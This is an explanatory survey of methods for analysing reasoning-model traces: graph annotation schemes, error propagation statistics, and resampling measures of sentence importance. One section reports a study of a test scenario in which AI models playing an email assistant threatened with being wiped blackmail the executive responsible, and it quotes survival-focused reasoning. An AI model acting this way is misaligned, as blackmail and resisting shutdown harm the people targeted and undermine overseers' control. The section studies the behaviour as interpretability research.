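The 2025 preview of *ReasoningFlow* requires a step's parents, the steps that link into it, to supply whatever its pronouns and symbols refer to, so that a reader could judge the step from those parents alone. If the same content appears several times, the annotator links to a nearby version if there is one, and otherwise to the earliest. The 2026 paper adds that the set of parents should be minimal, so that removing any one would leave too little to judge the step by.

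### Labels for steps and links

Each step gets one of eight labels, and a ninth label, Context, covers text from the user. A step is usually one sentence, but a sentence such as "That makes £8, but I should double-check" counts as two steps because its halves serve different functions. The examples below are invented.

| Label | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Gives the user's question or documents | "Orders over 10 pens get 10% off." |
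| Planning | Announces what to do next | "I should check whether the discount applies." |
| Fact | Brings in outside knowledge | "A pound is 100 pence." |
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier steps | "10% off £8 is £7.20." |
| Restatement | Repeats the question or an earlier step | "As before, there are 4 groups." |
| Assumption | Adopts a premise that may be false | "Suppose the discount didn't apply." |
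| Example | Gives an instance of a general idea | "Take an order of 11 pens." |
| Reflection | Expresses an opinion or feeling about earlier steps | "That seems too cheap." |
| Conclusion | Offers an answer, tentative or final | "The answer is £7.20." |

The fourteen link labels fall into four families.

| Family | Label | From the earlier step to the later one |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer | Premise to result |
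| | execute | Plan to the step that carries it out |
| | restate | Original to repetition |
| | elaborate-fact | General fact to a more specific one |
| | exemplify | Idea to example |
| Plan | proceed | Whatever motivates a plan to the plan |
| | verify | Step to the plan to check it |
| | decompose | Broad plan to one of its parts |
| | backtrack | Plan to the alternative that replaces it |
| Reflect | positive | Step to a reflection that approves of it |
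| | negative | Step to a reflection that rejects it |
| | uncertain | Step to a reflection that doubts it |
| Validate | support | Step to a separately derived step that agrees with it |
| | attack | Step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it |

The direction of the last two can be confusing at first. An attack link from step 3 to step 7 means that step 7 contradicts step 3.

### The pens trace as a graph

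Steps can draw on three parts of the question: the price, the discount rule and the request for the cost of 12 pens. Here is one reasonable annotation.

| Step | Label | Incoming links |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I need the price of 12 pens. | Planning | proceed from the request |
| 2. 12 pens make 4 groups of 3. | Reasoning | execute from 1; infer from the request and the price |
| 3. At £2 a group, that is £8. | Reasoning | infer from 2 and the price |
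| 4. Wait, I should check whether the discount applies. | Planning | verify from 3; proceed from the discount rule |
| 5. 12 is more than 10, so it does. | Reasoning | execute from 4; infer from the request and the discount rule |
| 6. 10% off £8 is £7.20. | Reasoning | infer from 3, 5 and the discount rule |
| 7. The answer is £7.20. | Conclusion | infer from 6 |

Some of these labels are debatable. Step 1 adds almost nothing to the request, so an annotator could call it a Restatement. No later step would then link to it, because links go to the original statement. Step 3 could be a Conclusion, since £8 is an answer the model might have stopped at. The annotation guide requires a link between any two Conclusions that answer the same question, so an attack link would then run from step 3 to step 7.

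The graph does solve two problems that the RST tree could not. First, step 4 gets the same label and the same verify link whether the order is for 12 pens or 9, and later steps record how the check turned out. Second, in the redundant version of the trace, the extra calculation at 60p a pen can have all three of its relations at once: an infer link from step 5, a support link from step 6 and an infer link to step 7.

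### Walking back from the answer

The 2025 preview suggests using the graph to find which steps an answer needs by looking at the conclusion's ancestors. These are the steps that link into the conclusion, the steps that link into those, and so on back to the question. Any other step is a candidate for removal.

The shortlist depends on which links you follow. Following only infer links from step 7 gives steps 6, 5, 3 and 2. This is a good list of the content the answer depends on. It includes step 5, which resampling tends to miss, but leaves out step 4, where the outcome could still have changed. Following execute links as well adds steps 1 and 4, so the shortlist then includes the whole trace.

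Following every link causes a worse problem in a long trace, because failed attempts can become ancestors of the answer. When a failed approach prompts a new plan, a proceed link runs from the failure to the plan. It seems better to follow only infer and execute links for the shortlist, and to list the verify, proceed and backtrack links separately as turning points worth testing.

The walk does cope with redundancy, since in the redundant pens trace it finds both derivations of £7.20.

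### How reliable the graphs are

Four of the researchers behind *ReasoningFlow* annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people working independently on each trace. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.885 for step labels and 0.919 for links, which is high for this kind of work. However, the annotators had helped design the scheme, and they all started from the same division into steps.

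When the annotators disagreed, it was most often about whether a step was Reasoning or something else. For example, one annotator labeled a sentence about using the midpoint formula as Reasoning and another labeled it as Planning. The link label tends to change too, from infer to execute, so such a disagreement can determine whether a step makes an infer-only shortlist.

Hand annotation is too slow for large collections, so language models annotated the rest in three stages. In the first, a program split each trace into paragraphs and Gemini 3 Flash divided these into steps, because models given a whole trace sometimes altered its wording or left segments of more than 10,000 characters. In the second, the same model labelled all the steps at once, with a separate pass for Conclusions because it had sometimes missed them. In the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro took one step at a time, listed the step's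 parents, and labelled each link with one of the labels allowed for that type of step.

Against the human annotations, Gemini 3 Flash scored an F1 of 0.865 on step labels. On links, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1 at 0.646, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.574. Agreement on links between Gemini 3.1 Pro and people had an alpha of 0.677, well below the 0.919 between people. These tests gave the models traces that people had already divided into steps.

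*ReasoningFlow* reports a much better link score of 0.869, but on an easier test. One person edited the automatic annotations of 30 traces, and the score compares the graphs before and after editing. An editor will probably leave a plausible link alone, and missing links are easy to overlook in a graph with hundreds of steps. The paper predicts lower agreement with annotations made from scratch.

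The full collection has 1,260 traces and about 248,000 steps. Annotating it cost about $2,600, or roughly $2 a trace, which is cheap compared with resampling, but the graphs vary in quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro's service failed repeatedly on 289 traces, so Gemini 3 Flash did all the annotation for those, although its link score on the human set was only 0.583.

Missing links affect the walk more than they affect the F1 score, because the walk needs an unbroken chain. If an annotator missed one link in ten at random, a chain of ten links would stay intact only about 35% of the time. The damage is usually smaller because many steps have more than one route to the conclusion. Still, a missing link can only make steps look less used. Repeating the annotation should help. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler graph that records only whether one step supports or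 contradicts another. It samples the labels several times and keeps a link only if enough samples agree.

### Most errors lead nowhere

*ReasoningFlow* uses its graphs mainly to follow mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each Reasoning step was correct, given the steps up to two links behind it. An error is unused if it is not a premise of any conclusion, directly or through other steps. The remaining errors support either a correct answer or a wrong one. The traces came from AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The first three models in the table are reasoning models and the last two are not.

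| Model | Questions | Errors | Unused | Feed a correct answer | Feed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| | GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| | GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| | GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
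| | GPQA | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | AIME | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| | GPQA | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

The paper's main finding is that in reasoning models 79.6% of errors never reach a conclusion, 6.0% feed into a correct answer and 14.4% feed into a wrong one. These are unweighted averages over the six rows for reasoning models, so GPT-oss-120B's 61 errors on AIME count as much as QwQ-32B's 3,398 on GPQA. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%, a slightly larger share that never reach a conclusion.

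In models without reasoning training, errors are generally more likely to reach the answer. DeepSeek-V3 on AIME is an exception, with 90% of its errors unused. However, the paper's discussion describes this rate as low, so either the figure or the description is wrong, and it is safer not to rely on that row.

The researchers checked 153 steps that the judge had flagged as errors and considered 61.4% clearly wrong, 19.0% somewhat wrong and 19.6% not wrong at all. If the judge flagged a correct step in an abandoned attempt, that step would count as an unused error.

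They also checked 30 unused errors for links the annotator had missed, and found them in three cases. Of the other 27 errors, twelve belonged to an approach the model gave up, ten were corrected soon afterwards, three depended on an assumption the model later rejected, and two were irrelevant facts. This is reassuring, but with a sample of 30, the true share of missed links could plausibly be as high as a quarter.

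When a second annotator model, GPT-5.1, graphed DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, 89.7% of errors were unused, almost the same as the original 89.3%. But the share of errors that feed a correct answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share that feed a wrong one fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors are unused therefore seems reliable, but the split among the rest depends on which model draws the graph.

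### Corrections and stated doubts

Many errors go unused because the model replaces them within a few steps. *ReasoningFlow* calls this local verification and counts 19.1 instances per trace, compared with 6.1 for checking a finished answer. When a later step explicitly contradicted an earlier one, the original was correct 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. Replacements also fed into a correct final answer more often than originals did (20% compared with 5%).

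Corrections improve the reasoning on average, but the 64% is odd. If the judge was right, the model was usually "correcting" something that was already correct. These figures also cover only cases where a model noticed a problem, so they don't show how many errors it missed.

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined that question using puzzles for which a program can check whether each deduction follows. A language model translates each step into an operation, such as deriving a result, making an assumption or closing off a branch, and a program applies these operations to a tree of the solution so far. In traces from the small model Qwen3-8B, the model's own checks seldom caught a deduction that its earlier results did not support, and the error carried through to the answer. Traces with a deduction that the earlier results ruled out had 2.9 times the odds of ending wrong, compared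 with traces of the same length on the same task. These findings don't really conflict with *ReasoningFlow*, which studied different models and tasks, because corrections can be good when they happen but still happen too rarely.

Models also comment on their own steps, and *ReasoningFlow* finds that these comments are related to whether the steps are correct. On AIME and GPQA, 78.1% of the steps that a reasoning model approved of were correct, compared with 66.2% of the steps it expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% of the steps it rejected. A model's stated doubt is still a weak guide to any single step, since nearly half of the rejected steps were correct. The gap in correctness between approved and rejected steps also varies with the annotator. On DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, it was about 29 percentage points in the original graphs and 15 in GPT-5.1's.

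The shortlist has a built-in bias, as Reflections show. The annotation guide allows that label only if the reasoning would still be logically complete without the step, so a Reflection is logically dispensable by definition. But a Reflection such as "That seems too cheap" could prompt a model to look for a mistake, and removing it might well then change the answer.

### Coarser trees

Other schemes for long traces are simpler but less detailed. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents LCoT2Tree, which turns a trace into a tree in five stages. First, a language model summarises the trace as a numbered sketch of its main steps. A program then cuts the trace into "thoughts" at cue words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The model matches each thought to steps in the sketch, then decides whether it continues the previous thought, explores, backtracks or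 verifies. Finally, the program places the thoughts in a tree whose depth follows the sketch, starting a new branch whenever the trace returns to an earlier point.

The pens trace has one cue word, so LCoT2Tree would cut it into two thoughts, steps 1 to 3 and steps 4 to 7. This split is too coarse for finding a load-bearing sentence because it puts the check in the same thought as the calculation it leads to. Cue words are also an unreliable guide to a step's function. Li and colleagues found that half of the steps flagged by cue words as premature changes of direction were leaving a branch that could no longer succeed.

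*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates two things that LCoT2Tree combines. Its tree shows which partial solutions depend on which, and a second layer records the order in which the model visited them, marking each move as calculation, verification or backtracking. Human reviewers judged about 80% of its automatic extractions correct on problems from MATH. The moves help compare styles of reasoning. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta were about equally accurate, but DeepSeek-R1 tried more routes and Grok 3 Mini Beta succeeded on more of its attempts.

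These schemes are better at describing whole traces than at picking out the load-bearing steps. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a tree's shape alone whether the answer was correct, and it beat a prediction from length by an average of 5.63 percentage points. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, improved on the tree by up to 2.5 points with a graph whose links come from an 8-billion-parameter model. They also scored the importance of each step and found that early planning mattered most in correct traces. As they point out, the scores measure what the classifier relied on, so they don't show that the model that wrote the trace relied on its planning steps.

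### What "unused" leaves out

The same caution applies to *ReasoningFlow*, whose links describe how a reader would connect the text. A step counts as unused if the annotation does not connect it to a conclusion as a premise, but that step could still have influenced the model. The paper found that its links matched poorly with influence measured by attention suppression.

Abandoned attempts are the clearest case. None of their steps is a premise of the answer, but a failed approach can still point the model to the right approach, and it can also do harm. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert traces from ten reasoning models into graphs and mark the abandoned steps. For all ten models, in both mathematics and science, traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were less likely to be correct than other traces for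 the same question.

That correlation could arise simply because a struggling model abandons more attempts. So Feng and colleagues also removed the failed branches from traces that had ended in a wrong answer, and accuracy rose substantially. The failed branches had apparently kept affecting the models' reasoning after they changed course, even though those branches count as unused in the graph.

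## Resampling the trace from each step

Resampling can detect influence that a graph of the text leaves out, because it doesn't depend on how the sentences seem to connect.

### The procedure

Bogdan and colleagues treat each trace as follows.

1. Cut the trace into sentences $S_1, \dots, S_M$.
2. For each sentence $S_i$, keep everything before it, delete the rest, and have the model write 100 rollouts. Each rollout begins with some sentence $T_i$ in place of $S_i$.
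3. Discard the rollouts in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$.
4. Compare the answers in the remaining rollouts with the answers in 100 rollouts that start just after $S_i$.

Step 4 needs no extra sampling, because continuing from just after one sentence is the same as continuing from just before the next.

For step 3, a small embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A program measures how closely two lists point in the same direction (their cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match). Bogdan and colleagues count a replacement as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. Counterfactual importance is then

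$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big],$$

where $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer with the sentence in place, $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer after resampling it, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from".

Here is the calculation for step 4 of the pens trace ("Wait, I should check whether the discount applies"), with a fresh set of invented counts. Of 100 rollouts from just before it, 60 begin with some version of the same check, so we discard them. The other 40 begin with something like "That settles the price", and 12 of them end at £7.20 and 28 at £8, or 30% and 70%. With step 4 in place, 92% end at £7.20 and 8% at £8. The importance of step 4 is

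$$0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.92} + 0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.08} \approx 1.18 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

Discarding rollouts changes the divergence a lot. If 55 of the 60 discarded rollouts ended at £7.20, putting them back would raise the share without step 4 to 67% and lower the divergence to about 0.26. Bogdan and colleagues call this unfiltered measure resampling importance. Resampling importance is low for any sentence the model was likely to write anyway, because most of the replacements are the same sentence in other words.

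### Forcing an early answer

A test that takes less compute stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues also ran this test, adding "Therefore, the final answer is" at each point and sampling 100 answers. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the answer distributions just before and just after it.

In the pens trace, a model forced to answer after step 3 would answer £8. It would probably still answer £8 after step 4, which only proposes a check. Suppose the share of £7.20 answers is 20% after step 5 and 98% after step 6. Step 6 then scores about 2.6 nats, while step 4 scores close to zero.

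The figure £7.20 first appears in step 6, but a model continuing from step 5 would nearly always take off the 10% on its own, which forced answering doesn't measure.

### Which kinds of sentence scored highest

The main experiment ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, on ten problems from MATH. Bogdan and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. The examples below are invented.

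| Category | Example | Counterfactual importance |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | "Let me price one group first." | High |
| Uncertainty management, including backtracking | "Wait, I should check whether the discount applies." | High |
| Problem setup | "I need the price of 12 pens." | Moderate to high |
| Fact retrieval | "Orders over 10 pens get 10% off." | Lower |
| Active computation | "10% off £8 is £7.20." | Lower |
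| Result consolidation | "So that's £8, less the discount." | Lower |
| Self-checking | "4 times 3 is 12, correct." | Lower |
| Final answer emission | "The answer is £7.20." | Lowest |

Active computation made up 32.7% of the sentences, more than any other category, but had little effect on the rollouts' final answers. Plans (15.5%) and uncertainty management (14.0%) had larger effects. Under forced answering, however, active computation caused the largest shifts. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same questions.

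The low score for computation is probably not an artefact of sample size. Computation sentences were less likely than plans to get a replacement with a different meaning, so their scores rest on fewer rollouts. But KL divergence can't go below zero, so noise in a small sample tends to push it up, and the small samples should, if anything, have raised computation's score.

A later study is a better reason for caution. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a simpler measure borrowed from reinforcement learning. The advantage of a step $a$ after a prefix $s$ is

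$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the chance that a rollout from the prefix ends at the answer the trace actually gave, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same chance with the step added. They call a step consequential if they can be at least 95% sure that it moves this chance by more than 10 percentage points, up or down.

They tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with an optional thinking mode. In correct traces, the steps most often consequential were uncertainty management and active computation with thinking on, and uncertainty management and self-checking with thinking off. In incorrect traces, the sentence stating the final answer was most often consequential in both modes.

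So uncertainty management ranks high in both studies, but computation is unimportant only in the first. One likely reason is that a 1.7-billion-parameter model gets more of its sums wrong, so getting one right affects the outcome more. The studies also differ in method, since Du and colleagues split traces at blank lines and don't discard similar replacements.

### The hexadecimal trace

The clearest single case from Bogdan and colleagues is the question of how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero is dropped.

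The model starts with the shortcut, multiplying 5 by 4 in sentence 8 to get 20 bits. It writes a question about whether that is always right in sentence 9, answers yes in sentence 10, and repeats the 20 in sentence 11. In sentence 12 it proposes verifying the result, either by converting the number or by checking for a leading zero. Sentence 13 begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value" and proposes converting 66666 to decimal and counting the bits from there.

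The share of rollouts that reach 19 falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

The rest of the trace follows from that choice. By sentence 33 the model has converted the number to 419,430 in decimal. This lies between $2^{18}$ (262,144) and $2^{19}$ (524,288), so by sentence 41 its answer is 19 bits. The conflict with 20 comes up in sentences 42 to 45. The model then repeats both calculations, gets the same results, and in sentence 66 suggests that leading zeros don't count. It switches between the two answers a little longer, and after sentence 73 every rollout ends at 19.

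The chance of a correct answer was still falling at sentence 12, which explicitly mentions the leading zero, and the model had already worked out 19 twice by sentence 66, which explains the mistake. Someone reading the trace might well pick one of these instead of sentence 13. Forced answering also misses sentence 13, because the model hasn't calculated anything new at that point.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 on other runs. One of them observes that the first digit is 6, "which in binary is 0110". That fact solves the problem, yet the run ended in a wrong answer. Another, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", led to the correct answer. These are single runs and can only illustrate the point, but they suggest that sentence 13 helped by leading the model to do ordinary arithmetic that would expose the error. The second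 example is also nearly a paraphrase of sentence 13, and the similarity filter is meant to remove such replacements.

### From one sentence to a later one

The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. Sentence-to-sentence importance is the change in the probability that some later sentence $S^{Fut}$ turns up, in any wording:

$$\text{importance}(S_i \to S^{Fut}) = P\big(S^{Fut} \in_{\approx} \{S_i, \dots, S_M\}\big) - P\big(S^{Fut} \in_{\approx} \{T_i, \dots, T_N\} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i\big).$$

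The symbol $\in_{\approx}$ means the rollout contains a sentence whose similarity to $S^{Fut}$ is above 0.8. If a version of step 5 appears in 95% of rollouts with step 4 and 30% of those without it, the importance of step 4 for step 5 is 0.65. A negative value means the earlier sentence makes the later one less likely.

One of the MATH problems is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. In an incorrect trace, the model gets a difference of 89 and writes "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raises by 0.32 the probability that the model decides to go through every step again. Much later, the model decides to recheck the 4s in the hundreds place, which raises the probability of the final-answer sentence by 0.41.

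The correct difference is 90. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so its late check of the hundreds place covered a part of the count that had no mistake. The measure captures what the doubt led to, but not whether any of it was useful.

Like counterfactual importance, this is a total effect. To isolate direct links, Bogdan and colleagues had to block the model's attention to particular sentences.

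### When a removed idea comes back

The filter checks only the first new sentence, so a removed idea can return later in the rollout. After "That settles the price", a rollout might continue "although with 12 pens there is a discount" and end at £7.20, which makes step 4 look less important than it is.

Macar and colleagues measure how stubbornly an idea returns, which they call its resilience. Their algorithm starts at the target sentence and repeats these steps:

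1. Resample from the current position to get a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is most similar to the original target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, move to that sentence, add one to the count and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise stop. The count is the resilience score.

This process also produces rollouts in which the idea never appears at all. A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only those:

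$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

The only change is in the condition, which now covers every sentence from position $i$ onwards.

Step 5 of the pens trace shows the difference, because the model usually writes it again if it is removed. Suppose 92% of rollouts end at £7.20 with step 5 in place, and 90% do when the model writes something else there and makes the comparison a sentence later. The counterfactual importance is then about 0.003. But if only 5% end at £7.20 when the comparison never appears in any form, the counterfactual++ importance is about 2.2.

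The drawback of the stricter condition is that it selects rollouts by what happens after the intervention. Rollouts that never compare 12 with 10 may be unusual in other ways, perhaps because the reasoning drifted from the question. Their answers would then reflect those differences as well as the missing comparison.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a test scenario in which some models resort to blackmail. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. At 4:53 pm, Alex learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

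The traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", but these self-preservation sentences had little measured effect on whether the model blackmailed. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, and moving an outcome from 50% to 54% gives a divergence of about 0.003. Sentences that form a plan scored higher. Ordinary counterfactual importance didn't show this difference because it was much the same for every category of sentence. Self-preservation sentences also had the lowest resilience in all four models, and the idea disappeared after about one to four rounds.

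The labelling rules make the low score more convincing. Sentences that both stated a plan and stressed survival counted as self-preservation, so that category's score could have included some of the effect of planning, but it was still almost zero. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are rationalisations and don't drive the decision.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the test can show. The prompt tells Alex to analyse what the situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and that instruction remains when a sentence about survival is removed. The model could also be disposed to avoid shutdown without writing about it. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't examine the model's internals, and they describe the result as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part.

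A rollout that contains no sentence resembling "email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair" can hardly end with Alex sending that email. Some of the effect of plans on blackmail therefore follows almost by definition, at least for plans that spell out the threat, which makes the higher score for plans less informative.

### What it costs

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, give a formula for the number of tokens that resampling takes. A rollout from a random point in a trace of $T$ tokens has to write about half the trace again, so $N$ rollouts from each of $K$ points take about $NKT/2$ tokens. The traces in the experiment by Bogdan and colleagues averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, which gives

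$$100 \times 144 \times \frac{4{,}200}{2} \approx 30 \text{ million tokens}$$

for one trace. This is as much text as writing the whole trace 7,200 times. All twenty traces would take about 600 million tokens.

The compute required grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more sentences to resample and each rollout is longer too. A trace ten times as long takes a hundred times the compute. When Du and colleagues studied the thinking model, they had to leave out the 19% of responses that had more than 600 steps. Counterfactual++ importance can take even more compute, since rollouts that never express an idea that keeps reappearing may be rare.

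The rollouts can run in parallel and share the computation for their common prefix, so the wait is shorter than you would expect from the token count. Bachmann and colleagues reduced the computation by using only 15 points per trace for much of their work, but this meant they couldn't tell which sentence within a stretch made the difference. Macar and colleagues think that choosing the points more cleverly could reduce the computation a lot, but for now they consider the method better suited to studying traces afterwards than to monitoring a model as it runs.

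### Where the estimates go wrong

The 0.8 similarity cutoff is the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, so across the whole collection about half of the replacements count as different, whatever they mean. Embeddings also respond to wording and topic. "12 is more than 10, so it does" and "12 isn't more than 10, so it doesn't" share nearly all their words, so a filter could easily treat them as equivalent and discard the replacement that would have changed the answer. Macar and colleagues use a different embedding model, so a sentence could pass the filter in one study and fail it in the other.

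When a sentence is very predictable, few rollouts replace it with something different. If 95 of 100 rollouts repeat the original sentence, only five are left to estimate the answers without it. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten such rollouts.

**Sampling noise.** Du and colleagues calculate that comparing two sets of 50 rollouts can reliably detect only shifts of about 28 percentage points or more when the starting chance is near 50%. Detecting a 10-point shift would take about 392 rollouts at each position. By the same formula, the 100 rollouts that Bogdan and colleagues used are enough to detect a shift of about 20 points, but the filter leaves fewer than 100.

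They solve this by pooling neighbouring positions. The chance of reaching a given answer often stays level for many steps and then jumps, so a level stretch of 25 steps with 50 rollouts each gives 1,250 rollouts on one side of the jump. To test this, they split the rollouts in half and looked for consequential steps in one half. Between 97% and 99% of those steps were also consequential in the other half, compared with only 10% to 36% when they compared each pair of neighbouring positions separately.

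The pooling can mislead when the chance rises gradually, because no single step is responsible for the rise. In simulations where the chance rose evenly over five steps, the method still picked out one of them 81% of the time. Du and colleagues estimate that such gradual rises are a small minority in real traces.

This makes it risky to resample one trace and pick out the few highest-scoring sentences. The finding about plans and backtracking is more trustworthy than any individual sentence's score because it averages over categories, and the twenty traces contained nearly 2,900 sentences. The hexadecimal pivot is an exception because the jump there was so large.

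If a model always solves a problem, no sentence can change the outcome by much. Bogdan and colleagues therefore chose problems that the model only sometimes solved, so their results describe its reasoning on problems near the limit of its ability. Du and colleagues found that nearly every trace on AIME problems had at least one consequential step, while traces on easier sets such as GSM8K were less likely to have any.

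A short formula shows why a predetermined step, such as step 5 of the pens trace, scores almost nothing. Suppose the model writes a step of a certain kind with probability $p$, and let $W$ be the chance of the answer when it writes something else. The chance before the step is an average of the two cases, $V = pQ + (1-p)W$, so

$$A = Q - V = (1 - p)(Q - W).$$

For step 4 of the pens trace, with $p = 0.6$, $Q = 0.92$ and $W = 0.30$, the advantage is about 0.25, compared with a full difference of 0.62. As $p$ approaches 1, the advantage goes to zero whatever the step contains. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it always gets right. Each intermediate result is logically necessary but has zero advantage. They consider this correct, since a step that was certain to appear changes no prediction. However, it means that a step with a low score isn't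 necessarily safe to delete.

When a trace derives the same result twice, resampling gives the higher score to whichever derivation comes first. In the version of the pens trace with a second derivation of £7.20 after step 6, resampling step 4 deletes everything that follows, including the second derivation, so step 4 can keep its high score. Resampling the second derivation leaves the first in place, so the second derivation's score will be close to zero.

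In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't fully handle sentences with several independent sufficient causes. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports the same difficulty with altering one step at a time, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. Its main experiments test groups of steps instead.

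*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) suggests how much of a trace can be redundant. The researchers replaced a step with a corrupted one, let the model continue, and estimated the step's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) from how often the correct answer was lost. Pruning the traces using these scores raised the average PNS per step from 0.41 to 0.88. Some of that rise is automatic, because pruning removes low-scoring steps. The test also covered only ten questions.

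### Following the chance of success

One can plot the chance of a correct answer along the whole trace instead of scoring sentences. Bachmann and colleagues call this chance the potential and estimate it from 128 rollouts at each point. They prove that, on average over traces that end correctly, the potential never falls from one token to the next. This is partly a selection effect, because the average potential over all traces stays level, while the traces that end correctly are those in which it tended to rise.

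Individual traces are much less orderly. The table shows how often three patterns occurred in correct traces on AIME 2024 problems, with each trace cut into 20 chunks. The last two models are reasoning models.

| Model | Rises by over 40 points in one chunk | Falls by at least 30 points at some stage | Still below 5% just before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
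| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% | 0% |

The large single rises in potential fit the idea that a few steps account for most of the progress. Some of these steps are what a mathematician would call insights, such as noticing that a problem is symmetrical. Others are baffling. In one trace, the potential rose little when the model set up a difficult pair of equations and solved for the first unknown, then rose a great deal when it substituted that value to find the second, although a human would expect the harder part to bring the larger rise.

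The last column mostly reflects lucky guesses. In one trace from Qwen3-0.6B, the potential stays flat through a long argument that looks relevant, and then the model outputs the correct answer with a note that the argument doesn't support it. A resampling score would correctly assign all the importance to the final sentence here.

Many traces have no turning point. Du and colleagues measured the share of responses in which the chance of a correct answer stayed above one half from the first step to the last. Switching on Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode raised that share from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But each rollout from the first step still contains a full chain of thought, so the result shows that the model reliably finds some route to the answer, not that it could have answered without reasoning.

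*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tests whether reaching a particular point in a trace is worth more than starting again, by comparing continuing from that point with spending the same total number of tokens on fresh attempts. A trace contained a point whose value fresh attempts could not match in only 1 of 178 cases. A sentence like number 13 in the hexadecimal trace can therefore be decisive for its own trace even though another attempt may solve the problem in a different way.

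However, when Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the first 20% of a stronger model's trace, the weaker models began to solve problems they had previously failed. This worked even across model families, such as when Qwen3-0.6B continued traces from GPT-OSS-20B.

### Many traces at once

Sampling a hundred rollouts from every sentence provides detailed information about one trace, but that trace may not be typical. Macar and colleagues also tried using more traces with fewer rollouts from each sentence. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, using eight prompts on which its decisions varied. For each résumé and version of the candidate's name, they collected 500 traces and resampled each trace only once from each sentence. They sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters of similar meaning and calculated how much, on average, a sentence from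 each cluster changed the rate of "yes" decisions.

One rollout per sentence gives almost no information about an individual trace, but the average over hundreds of similar sentences is much steadier. On one résumé, "But the question is whether to interview" raised the rate of "yes" by 4.9 percentage points, apparently because it made clear that this wasn't a final hiring decision. On another, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the rate by 5.9 points.

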